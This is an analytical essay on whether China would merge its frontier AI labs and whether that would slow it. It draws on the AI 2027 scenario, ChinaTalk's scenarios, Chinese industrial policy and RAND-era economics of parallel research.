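# Whether China would consolidate its AI labs and fall behind, and the record of state-led industrial consolidation

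## China's AI labs and what consolidation means

China has about ten frontier labs, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available. Most are private, and they compete hard with one another. Some forecasters expect the Chinese state to end this rivalry by merging the labs into one national project or by backing only a few of them. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, Beijing pools its labs' researchers and chips. Other observers expect the rivalry to last. Those who expect a merger disagree about whether it would help China catch up with the leading US labs or slow it down.

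Whether China would consolidate its AI labs, and whether that would set it back, matters for several US policy decisions. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the case for these controls depends partly on how Beijing would react to a chip shortage. If Beijing pooled its chips and pooling worked, the controls would delay China less than they seem to. Proposals for a US national AI project are more persuasive to people who see China as a unified rival. If Washington expects China to merge its labs and fall behind, it can let US companies spend longer on safety testing. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) argues that Washington is wrong to assume that Beijing directs the whole effort, and that the US response is already based on this assumption. In Lin's view, market forces drive China's AI rise as much as the state does.

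### The developers

As of December 2026, the leading US labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a rotating Chinese cast of dozens. The number of Chinese labs depends on what counts as one. Lin cites a count of 5,100 AI firms, but most of them train nothing near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, picked six companies as among the most notable when it studied Chinese job postings. A reasonable working figure is ten, made up of five large technology platforms and five independent start-ups.

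The platforms can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao and probably earns the most from AI. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts its share of the $11 billion at $4 billion. Tencent, known for the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and has invested in all five independents. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, within months of ChatGPT. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, is important mainly for its hardware. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a full set of Huawei substitutes for American products, including the Ascend chips, the software for programming them, and cloud services.

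WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholders through Chinese corporate filings, is the best guide to the independent labs. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund. Yang Zhilin leads Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded the same year. Its Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. MiniMax, which Yan Junjie co-founded in Shanghai in 2021, makes language and video models. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft researcher, co-founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. None of the five began as a state-owned company.

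The five labs are short of revenue, though so far not of capital. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan (about $680 million) in a year on revenue of 724 million yuan. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of roughly $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have no older business whose profits could cover the shortfall. Investors have covered it instead. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing. If investors stopped funding the labs, some of the five would have to find a buyer or a rescuer, whatever Beijing planned for the industry.

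### The parts of the state

The Communist Party's top leaders set China's AI strategy. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, trace how it passes down to the State Council (China's cabinet), then to provinces and cities, and finally to companies, and how influence also runs back up. The State Council issued the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and, in August 2025, the "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for using AI across the economy.

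Several agencies below the cabinet would have a part in any consolidation:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency. It launched a national network of computing hubs in 2022.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) draws up plans for particular industries. With the finance ministry it oversees a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The nickname "Big Fund" properly belongs to a different pot of money, the state's semiconductor fund, though people sometimes stretch it to cover both.
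- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. AI companies must file their public chatbots and similar services with it, which gives it a say over what reaches the market.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of the central government's companies. None of the ten developers is one of them.

That last fact reflects policy. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, find that Beijing means to reserve upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive sectors for state-owned enterprises, and to leave fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms under political oversight. This does not guarantee that AI will stay in private hands, because frontier AI now fits both descriptions. It moves fast, but it is also becoming very expensive and very relevant to security. According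 to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the central government has not yet settled on a single approach to AI.

Provincial and city governments use their own money to bid against each other for AI companies, because officials win promotion by showing results in the sectors Beijing has marked as strategic. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, refunds up to 60 percent of what a company spends on computing and is preparing a $13 billion investment fund, according to American Affairs. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that finance favoured AI firms, sometimes firms in another province.

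All this makes a merger politically awkward, because at least one local government would lose its champion. The leadership dislikes the duplication, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. But as DiPippo and colleagues point out, the local offices that carry out industrial policy still answer mainly to local governments. Local resistance may weaken because falling land sales have cut deeply into provincial and city revenue.

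### Four degrees of consolidation

Consolidation is a reduction in the number of independent decision-makers in an industry through mergers, forced exits, pooled resources or common control. It is state-led when a government orders it, pays for it or makes it a condition of support.

Much consolidation happens without government direction. Around 2024 Chinese media and investors spoke of six "AI tigers", which Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, lists as Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and 01.AI. WireScreen's 2026 list omits Baichuan and 01.AI. In between, ByteDance escalated a price war by cutting the price of Doubao by 99 percent in May 2024, and Lin says the price war gutted the middle tier of the industry. Meanwhile, three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have started to build their own language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model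 Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. A shrinking list of labs would therefore not prove that Beijing planned it, and the list is not clearly shrinking at the moment.

When people say that China will "consolidate" its labs, they may mean any of four things, which differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest is **state money in several rivals**, which already exists. WireScreen found government bodies among the ultimate owners of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and state investors joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026. Cheng and Lim examined company constitutions and contracts at an earlier set of AI firms and found that the state typically holds a minority stake and leaves daily management to the founders. The four labs are still separate, and the stakes would amount to consolidation only if the state used them to make the companies divide up the work or stop competing.

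The next form of consolidation is **shared compute or data**. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and analysts often measure it as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The NDRC's network, with eight planned hubs, sends work from the coastal cities to data centres in provinces where power is cheap. Yu sums up the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls it managed pluralism. Competition survives as long as companies rent this capacity and decide for themselves what to train on it. It would end if chips became so scarce that an agency had to ration them, because the agency would then decide which training runs happen.

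According to American Affairs, the data centres of Guizhou, a poor province that specialises in computing, add up to roughly 47,000 H100s, about a quarter of what the US company xAI controls at a single site in Memphis. Pooling several hubs would produce a large machine by Chinese standards, but it would not increase the total number of chips in the country.

Labs can share knowledge without merging. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, it also published a technical report and key parts of the model's training system, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Its competitors can learn from all of it and still compete. This weakens the case for a merger, since a usual benefit of merging is that researchers no longer have to rediscover each other's results.

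A much bigger step is **a short list of favoured firms**, with the rest squeezed out. The favoured firms are called national champions, meaning companies that a government supports with money, contracts or protection so that they can compete with foreign leaders. China's science ministry has named a whole group of mostly private firms AI national champions, and *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* (Kam, 2026) applies the term to start-ups in general, including makers of chips and robots. A label used this widely doesn't show that other firms have been squeezed out. Better evidence is what happens to the companies left off the list, particularly whether they can still get chips, capital and permission to launch products.

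The most complete form of consolidation would be **one merged project**, with one leadership and one budget for training. Nothing like it exists in Chinese AI today. It would also be the form most exposed to the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will rescue a firm or project that loses money, which weakens the pressure to stop bad projects. A government would find it much harder to let its only lab fail than to let one of five fail. It would also find it harder to tell that the lab was failing, because there would be no domestic rival to compare it with.

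Evidence for one degree of consolidation is at best weak evidence for the next. A state fund that buys shares in DeepSeek may have no wish to merge it with Moonshot. The US, with three leading labs, currently has a more concentrated frontier than China. If China narrowed its field to three, it would have as many leading labs as the US but would have reached that number differently.

### Two causal claims

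"China will consolidate and fall behind" can mean that consolidation would cause China to fall behind, or that falling behind would cause China to consolidate. In the second case, a government that sees itself losing decides it can no longer have five teams doing the same work.

The implications for export controls depend on whether falling behind would lead China to merge its AI labs, and whether merging them would slow it further. If both are true, export controls would slow China in two ways, by denying it chips and by provoking a harmful reorganisation. If falling behind leads China to merge its labs but merging helps them catch up, the controls would partly offset their own effect. If falling behind doesn't lead to mergers, the controls can be judged on their direct effects.

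The historical record is easy to misread because merged industries would tend to lag foreign leaders whether merging set them back or they were merged because they were already behind. Governments tend to merge industries that are in trouble, so finding many laggards among merged industries is little evidence of what the mergers did. Consolidation and falling behind may also have a common cause. A shortage of chips, for example, would hold Chinese labs back and make pooling resources attractive, even if pooling itself made no difference to their progress.

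There is some evidence against the simple claim that falling behind would lead China to merge its AI labs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 Beijing has loosened its control over AI companies when it felt technologically weak and tightened it when it felt strong. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how far China had fallen behind, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in response to objections from companies and scholars. I would not rely on this evidence too heavily, because it covers only a few cycles of loosening and tightening and concerns regulation more than the number of firms. Beijing might well respond differently to a lag it saw as a threat to national security than to one it saw as an economic problem.

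### Five questions for the historical cases

Governments have merged computer makers, chip makers, car companies and aircraft builders. Asking the same five questions about each case lets us compare them.

1. **What was merged, and by what pressure?** A pooled research programme is a different thing from a single company, and a subsidy with conditions is different from an order. The answer places the case among the four degrees.
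2. **Did domestic rivals survive?** Many famous "national projects" left several competitors standing, and their success may owe as much to the competition as to the project.
3. **Was the target catch-up or frontier work?** Catch-up copies a known target that others have reached. Frontier work searches for something nobody has yet built, so nobody can be sure in advance which approach deserves the money. Chinese labs do some of both.
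4. **Where did the industry stand against the foreign leader five to ten years later?** A shorter period mostly catches the disruption of the merger itself, and over a longer one too many other things happen.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Protected home markets, foreign technology, military orders, a change in the technology or plain luck can each make a merger look better or worse than it was. The state of the industry before the merger is important as well, because an industry that was already sinking may have gone on sinking for the same old reasons.

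## Scenarios and arguments about a single Chinese AI project

The best-known account of China merging its labs is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that forecasters wrote to make their predictions concrete. *AI 2027* describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. To avoid singling out real companies, the forecasters invented OpenBrain, the leading US company, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one.

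### The merger in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, and its best lab is about six months behind OpenBrain. China relies on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips roughly three years behind the leading ones. The scenario's notes put China's total at 3 million H100 equivalents, double the figure a year earlier. Huawei supplies a little over half of the increase, and the rest comes from smuggling and legal imports.

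In the AI 2027 scenario, China's General Secretary has long preferred factories to software and distrusts software companies. Party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are still finishing their current projects. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide the work among their data centres, so that one might train a new model while another produces data for it. Over about a year, the best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent.

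In the scenario, the state builds the collective a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with housing for the researchers. The collective now uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the site. It doesn't get more because much of the remaining compute runs services such as social media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters, and some companies had already secured chips for other uses. By February 2027 the site alone holds 40 percent of China's AI compute, or 2 million H100 equivalents. OpenBrain still has twice as much compute as the whole collective.

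That month Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because the site has no outside network connections.

In *AI 2027*, China consolidates its AI labs because it is falling behind. It trails because it has fewer and worse chips, and because its weaker models give its researchers less help in finding better algorithms. Merging the labs doesn't close the gap, so Beijing resorts to theft. But the merger doesn't cause the gap either, so *AI 2027* doesn't support the claim that consolidation would make China fall behind.

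### Why pooling helps China in the authors' model

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its scenario, quantifies the reasoning. It estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. In both countries, many companies split the chips. Google, which probably had the most compute, held about 15 percent of the world's supply, and DeepSeek held barely 1 percent. On this view, the important measure is how much compute a country gathers in a single project.

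Suppose China has 15% of global compute and puts 10 percentage points of that into one project, while the leading US company has 15% to 20%. The US company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, whereas Google has about 15 times as much as DeepSeek. This is why China's forecast lag is only three to six months through 2028, even though the US has five times as much compute nationally.

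Nearly all of this gain comes from chips. The same post argues that talent matters much less, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers makes progress only 25 times faster. The post also argues that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between companies and countries. If both points hold, merging research teams would add little, and Beijing could get most of the benefit of the full merger in the story by steering new chips to one lab and leaving the others independent.

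It's also unclear how firmly the scenario's team expected such a complete merger. *Why America Wins* lists fast and nearly total Chinese centralisation among its "conservative assumptions", meaning assumptions generous to China. Yet Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on high-level matters such as government involvement. Both can be true if the team expected some state-led pooling, but not necessarily this much this soon.

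### The steps with less support

The estimate of a six-month lag is based on DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. The real gap is judged to have been wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model in-house for months.

The scenario gives much less support for the political step. The General Secretary changes his mind because hawks warn him, but the scenario doesn't explain why he picks nationalisation. The Party was already pushing hard on semiconductors, so giving chip makers more money would have been an obvious alternative response to a chip shortage.

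In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean 2025), a later scenario by *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean, the Politburo worries in late 2026 that China may never catch up, and it triples support for the chip supply chain from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion. The story's "AI National Champions" are chip designers, memory makers and equipment firms, including Huawei and SMIC. Several Chinese AI companies still exist in 2033 and independently invent the same new learning method, although Dean's summary also describes China as already centralised by then. Dean wrote the story in three days and warns that he did little research for it. Still, it starts from much the same lag as *AI 2027* and has Beijing respond differently, which suggests that the lag alone doesn't determine what Beijing would do.

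*AI 2027* also says little about how officials would get rival labs to hand their weights and chips to DeepCent. Founders, investors and local governments would all have reasons to resist, and researchers might too. *Why America Wins*, by the same group, argues that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. But in *AI 2027*, China's researchers are due to move to secure quarters at Tianwan, and the scenario doesn't mention anyone leaving.

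AI 2027 does include some technical drawbacks of pooling. DeepCent has to combine chips of different makes and qualities, which slows its training and makes failures more likely. The stolen Agent-2 then fixes most of these problems within a month or so. The merger's success in the story therefore depends partly on the theft.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

The leader's change of mind is the weakest step, and it depends on what China's leaders believe about AGI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an imaginary debate about this in early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the US to AGI, and a Skeptic.

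The Believer points out that the Politburo stressed developing AGI in 2023. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that a *People's Daily* article explained it in that sense a couple of months later. When the industry ministry then offered funding under the AGI label, the projects it described would build data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Believer has better evidence from 2025, when DeepSeek's founder met Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. The Skeptic says that the leaders meet many companies, and that the policies that followed were about putting AI into products.

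The Believer also sees proof of commitment in the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of AI support over five years. The Skeptic notes that the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid speculative research. An earlier "AI megaproject" ended up funding dozens of small projects.

The exchange about chips is the most relevant to consolidation. The Believer says China has no giant computing clusters because of export controls. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they are spread across small sites and many sit idle. The Skeptic thinks China has enough chips but lacks belief in AGI, because anyone convinced that AGI was close would already have gathered the chips in one place.

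ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in the debate, mainly because of government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it, though several founders were openly pursuing it. It said it might change its mind if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their public tone. Centralisation would come too late to help predict consolidation, since it is the thing being predicted, but a change in what leaders say could come earlier.

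Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China later in 2025. They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that top leaders had not made it a national priority. Beijing wanted AI adoption to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, and it had just passed a law to strengthen the rights of private businesses. They saw no sign of heavy spending on a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that the real race is between US companies, which use the idea of a Chinese rival to lobby against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example of a company promoting the idea of a race with China. The chief executive of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War".

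Other analysts disagree. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) says that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised system of technology planning. Johnson's examples include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry backed in 2020. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also says that the national government shares DeepSeek's aim of building AGI.

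Even if Johnson is right, Beijing won't necessarily merge the labs. A new state-backed institute adds a competitor. A government can want AGI badly and still think that rival companies are the quickest way to get it. It could also merge its labs without believing in AGI, to save money or to keep a dangerous model under control.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, has since described China's leaders as much calmer than those in the story. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, calls them "blasé" about the possibility that US models will be one to two years ahead of theirs. If that is accurate, the story's six-month lag probably would not have provoked them into nationalising an industry. Beijing's response to the chip shortage has so far been milder than nationalisation. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*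 (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds that the plan is meant to get more out of existing chips through infrastructure planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud services.

### Whether a US project would trigger a Chinese one

Some Americans want their government to pool the country's AI research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for this on security grounds, warning that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. It cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. One objection is that such a project could lead China to start its own, because Chinese leaders would take it as proof that Washington thinks AGI is close and decisive.

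If ChinaTalk's Skeptic is right that Beijing mainly lacks belief in AGI, the objection is serious. Chinese officials can dismiss what US chief executives say about AGI as marketing, but they would find it much harder to dismiss the US government taking over the country's most valuable companies and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one project.

Besides merging its labs, China could respond by spending more on chips, trying to sabotage the US project or proposing a treaty. *AI 2027* also does not illustrate the objection, because China nationalises first in the story. The US president considers taking over OpenBrain only after it has built Agent-2, and technology executives talk him out of it.

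A US project might also put more pressure on Beijing to merge its labs while reducing what it would gain from doing so. By the AI Futures Project's figures, pooling its chips brings China close to the US only because the US does not pool its own. If both countries pooled all their chips, the US advantage would return to about five to one.

### A dangerous model as the trigger

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, considers what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the White House in effect began to license frontier models. Its fictional example is GLM 6, a future model from Zhipu.

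In the first scenario, Zhipu releases the weights of GLM 6 as usual. Security experts discover within days that the model can find unknown software flaws, and by then nobody can recall it. Beijing tolerates the release and tightens its licensing for later models.

In the second scenario, Zhipu and the internet regulator, the CAC, restrict access to the model. Ministries and state companies such as the national grid operator get access first and use the time to fix their own systems, while China's intelligence service looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be blamed for releasing it. By the time ordinary Chinese firms get access, other labs have built something similar, so competition continues.

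The third scenario is much closer to consolidation. Companies must report every major update and give the state exclusive first access. The full GLM 6 stays inside Zhipu and government bodies, including the military, and the public gets a weakened version. Officials "persuade" other labs to sign over much of their compute to Zhipu, and the CAC occasionally takes their star researchers. The other labs still exist, but they progress slowly and can't release their weights.

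Each of the four writers gave odds:

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret model and favoured lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan and Lily both doubt the third scenario, arguing that private labs have produced the breakthroughs and that Beijing has reason to doubt the state could do as well. Aqib was impressed that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, apparently without close official scrutiny.

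Zhang stresses China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme and the hidden industrial cities that Mao built in the interior. She argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory, and that outsiders can't estimate China's AI compute with any confidence. Staff would be harder to hide, because China has few top researchers and they know one another. She therefore expects the state to absorb part of an existing lab rather than build a secret one from scratch.

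If Zhang is right, the lack of visible evidence for a central project is a weaker reason to doubt that one exists than ChinaTalk's Skeptic assumed. In the third scenario, Beijing takes control because a Chinese lab has caught up, which reverses the causation in *AI 2027*. This fits Singer and Sheehan's finding that the state tightens control when it feels technologically strong. Closing the gap could then make consolidation more likely, and if the other labs slowed down, as they do in the scenario, the gap might open again.

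### The prediction for mid-2026 and what happened

AI Futures Project has checked only the early part of its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It also found the top US companies within about two months of one another, whereas OpenBrain's rivals in the scenario trail by three to nine months. The grading gives no verdict on China, and by early October the group had not posted a grading of 2026, the year in which the scenario's Chinese merger begins. The group's newer work on China covers other subjects. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when China could build the machines that print advanced chips, and *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence.

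As of December 2026, the conditions that trigger the merger in *AI 2027* largely hold, but the merger hasn't happened. Chinese labs trail the US leaders, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds them short of compute and capital. Yet in July, around when the story's General Secretary nationalises AI research, Moonshot published the weights of its best model and Xi praised openness at a Shanghai AI conference. In October DeepSeek was still raising money from investors. Traders on a small prediction market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, had earlier put the chance of nationalisation at 9 percent. However, the story's first stage, in which labs only exchange ideas, would be hard to see from outside. The merger may also be late. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, events due in mid-2026 would arrive around March 2027, although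 most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule by its authors' own assessment.

### What scenarios can and cannot show

Detail makes a scenario useful but also unlikely to come true as written. Lifland told AXRP that the team deliberately made specific guesses that it thought improbable. Other features were left over from earlier drafts. For example, OpenBrain is far ahead because OpenAI seemed to be leading when the team began writing in early 2024. The team later expected a closer race, but changing this would have meant rewriting much of the story. A reader can't tell from the text which features of the Chinese storyline the team would have defended and which had become too hard to change.

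Writing a detailed scenario requires putting events in order, which gives observers something to look for. If *AI 2027* were on track, rival Chinese labs would start sharing unreleased weights, and most new chips would go to one site. Under ChinaTalk's third scenario, labs would instead lose compute to a favoured competitor and need permission to publish models they would once have released freely.

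Scenarios are much weaker evidence about how likely a merger is. ChinaTalk's four writers work together and discussed the same news, yet their odds for the secret model ranged from 10 to 45 percent. Scenarios are even weaker evidence about whether a merger would help, because their writers decide the result. In AI 2027, DeepCent benefits from pooling because the writers believe compute matters most. In ChinaTalk's scenario, Zhipu's rivals slow down because the writers expect labs to suffer when they lose chips and staff. Neither story tests whether a merged lab would choose research projects better or worse than several competing labs would.

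## What economic theory says about merging research labs

In the 1950s economists at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force, asked how many rival teams a government should pay to solve one problem. They and later economists were thinking of fighter aircraft, factories and Soviet ministries, not AI. Their theories reach different conclusions mostly because they start from different assumptions about how much an attempt costs, how uncertain the route to a solution is and who provides the money.

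### The case for merging

A lab pays for a training run once, however many people later use the model, so five labs that train similar models pay five times for much the same thing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and proposed that the US and its allies carry them out in one joint project. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run would require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, far more than even DeepSeek's latest funding round.

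High fixed costs can still leave room for more than one lab. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if revenue is more than double the cost of development, two projects can split it and both survive. Suppose the market is worth $12 billion and a competitive model costs $5 billion to develop. Two labs with $6 billion each would cover their costs, but three with $4 billion each would not.

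Pooling also makes larger experiments possible. If five labs with 20,000 chips each merge, they can test an idea that works only in a run on 100,000 chips, which none of them could do alone.

The argument from shared know-how goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Information is expensive to produce and cheap to pass on, so once somebody has it, the best use is to give it to everyone. A company that does this loses its profit, so it keeps secrets. Arrow concluded that researchers should choose each step using everything already learned, which requires information to flow freely between projects, and that full decentralisation can't provide this. A merged lab could at least share its failures internally. Open publication gives some of the same benefit without a merger.

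### Counting independent attempts

The main argument against merging is that it leaves fewer chances to be right. Suppose *n* labs each try to make the same breakthrough, and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single lab fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If five labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. A merged lab would have to exceed 67 percent to improve on this, which is more than three times the chance of any lab it replaced. If two of the five only copy each other, there are four independent attempts, and the figure falls to 59 percent. If all five copy one another, it falls to 20 percent, and merging them would not lower the chance of success.

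| Chance of success per lab | One lab | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row resembles catch-up work, where most attempts succeed. There, replacing five labs with one that is no better than any of them lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points and saves four labs' budgets. In the middle row, the same merger lowers the chance by 47 points.

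In the model, competition can also produce too many labs. If each lab has a 20 percent chance of success, adding a fifth raises the country's chance from 59 to 67 percent, a gain of 8 points. But if the labs are equally likely to come first, the fifth lab's own chance of winning is a fifth of 67 percent, or about 13 percent. The other 5 points come from races its rivals would otherwise have won. A lab that counts the full 13 percent may enter when the country would be better off spending the money elsewhere. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows more generally that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

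The formula leaves out returns to scale within a lab. It holds *p* fixed when the labs merge, although a merged lab would have more chips and could run larger experiments. How far *p* would rise depends partly on how many chips China has to pool. The formula also leaves out learning between labs. Scherer (2011) argues in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the case for running projects one after another is stronger when each finished project improves the odds of the next, while the case for running them side by side is stronger when teams learn from each other as they go.

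Treating success as all or nothing may understate the value of rivalry. Two labs that both succeed may produce models with different strengths, which would make the second success valuable too. Scherer finds that such differences also strengthen the case for parallel work.

### When parallel attempts pay

Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, gave the classic example in a 1961 paper. In Scherer's account of it, the Air Force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design will work. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best one, or build one at a time and stop when it finds a good design.

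| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Developing two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than developing one, because the second makes it less likely that the Air Force ends up with a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, developing three at once is the best of the parallel strategies. Scherer added an option that Nelson had left out, which is to develop prototypes one after another. This saves about $10 million compared with developing three at once but takes 19 months longer. A government should probably work in sequence if it is in no hurry and pay for speed if it thinks it is in a race.

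*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel work is favoured when the Air Force wants a large advance, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much labs can learn from small training runs. If small runs reliably predict large ones, they are cheap prototypes, and China could keep several teams at that stage and pool chips only for the final run. If labs can judge an idea only at full scale, five prototypes cost as much as five finished models, and the case for merging is much stronger.

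Nelson's example supports making several attempts, but they need not have different owners, because the Air Force was a single buyer paying for several designs. The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of one buyer doing this. By Scherer's account, US authorities initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges, which poorer countries have since come to prefer, were among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled the production plant less than a year later.

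A merged Chinese lab could copy this arrangement by running five internal teams, if its managers were willing to keep funding four that might prove unnecessary.

### Choosing the winner too early

In a comment published with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch, also of RAND, explained why governments often stop paying for rival attempts. Before the Second World War, US aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps tested them against each other in flight. The winner got a production contract and the losers lost the money they had spent. By the early 1960s, the Air Force usually chose a design from drawings and paid one company to develop it, because developing a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion.

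Hitch thought this worked badly. Companies exaggerated what their designs could do, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals. Once the Air Force had chosen a company, that company no longer faced competition, so the Air Force had to supervise it closely.

The rising cost of training gives Beijing the same reason to choose early. But officials would then have to compare the labs' plans for models that don't exist yet, and each lab would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence came in. Applied to AI, this would favour waiting to merge the labs until full-size models had shown which approach worked.

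### The monopolist's weaker reason to innovate

Arrow also compared what a monopolist and a competitive industry would gain from an invention. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and a cheaper production method would raise this to $14 billion. The monopolist gains only $4 billion, because the new profit replaces the old one. If the industry is competitive instead, an outside inventor can license the method to it and collect the whole $14 billion in royalties, provided the method cuts costs so far that the old one no longer limits the price.

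For smaller improvements, an inventor in a competitive industry still gains more than a monopolist would, but the gap is narrower. The inventor earns the cost saving on everything the industry produces. A monopolist restricts output to keep prices high, so it saves on fewer units.

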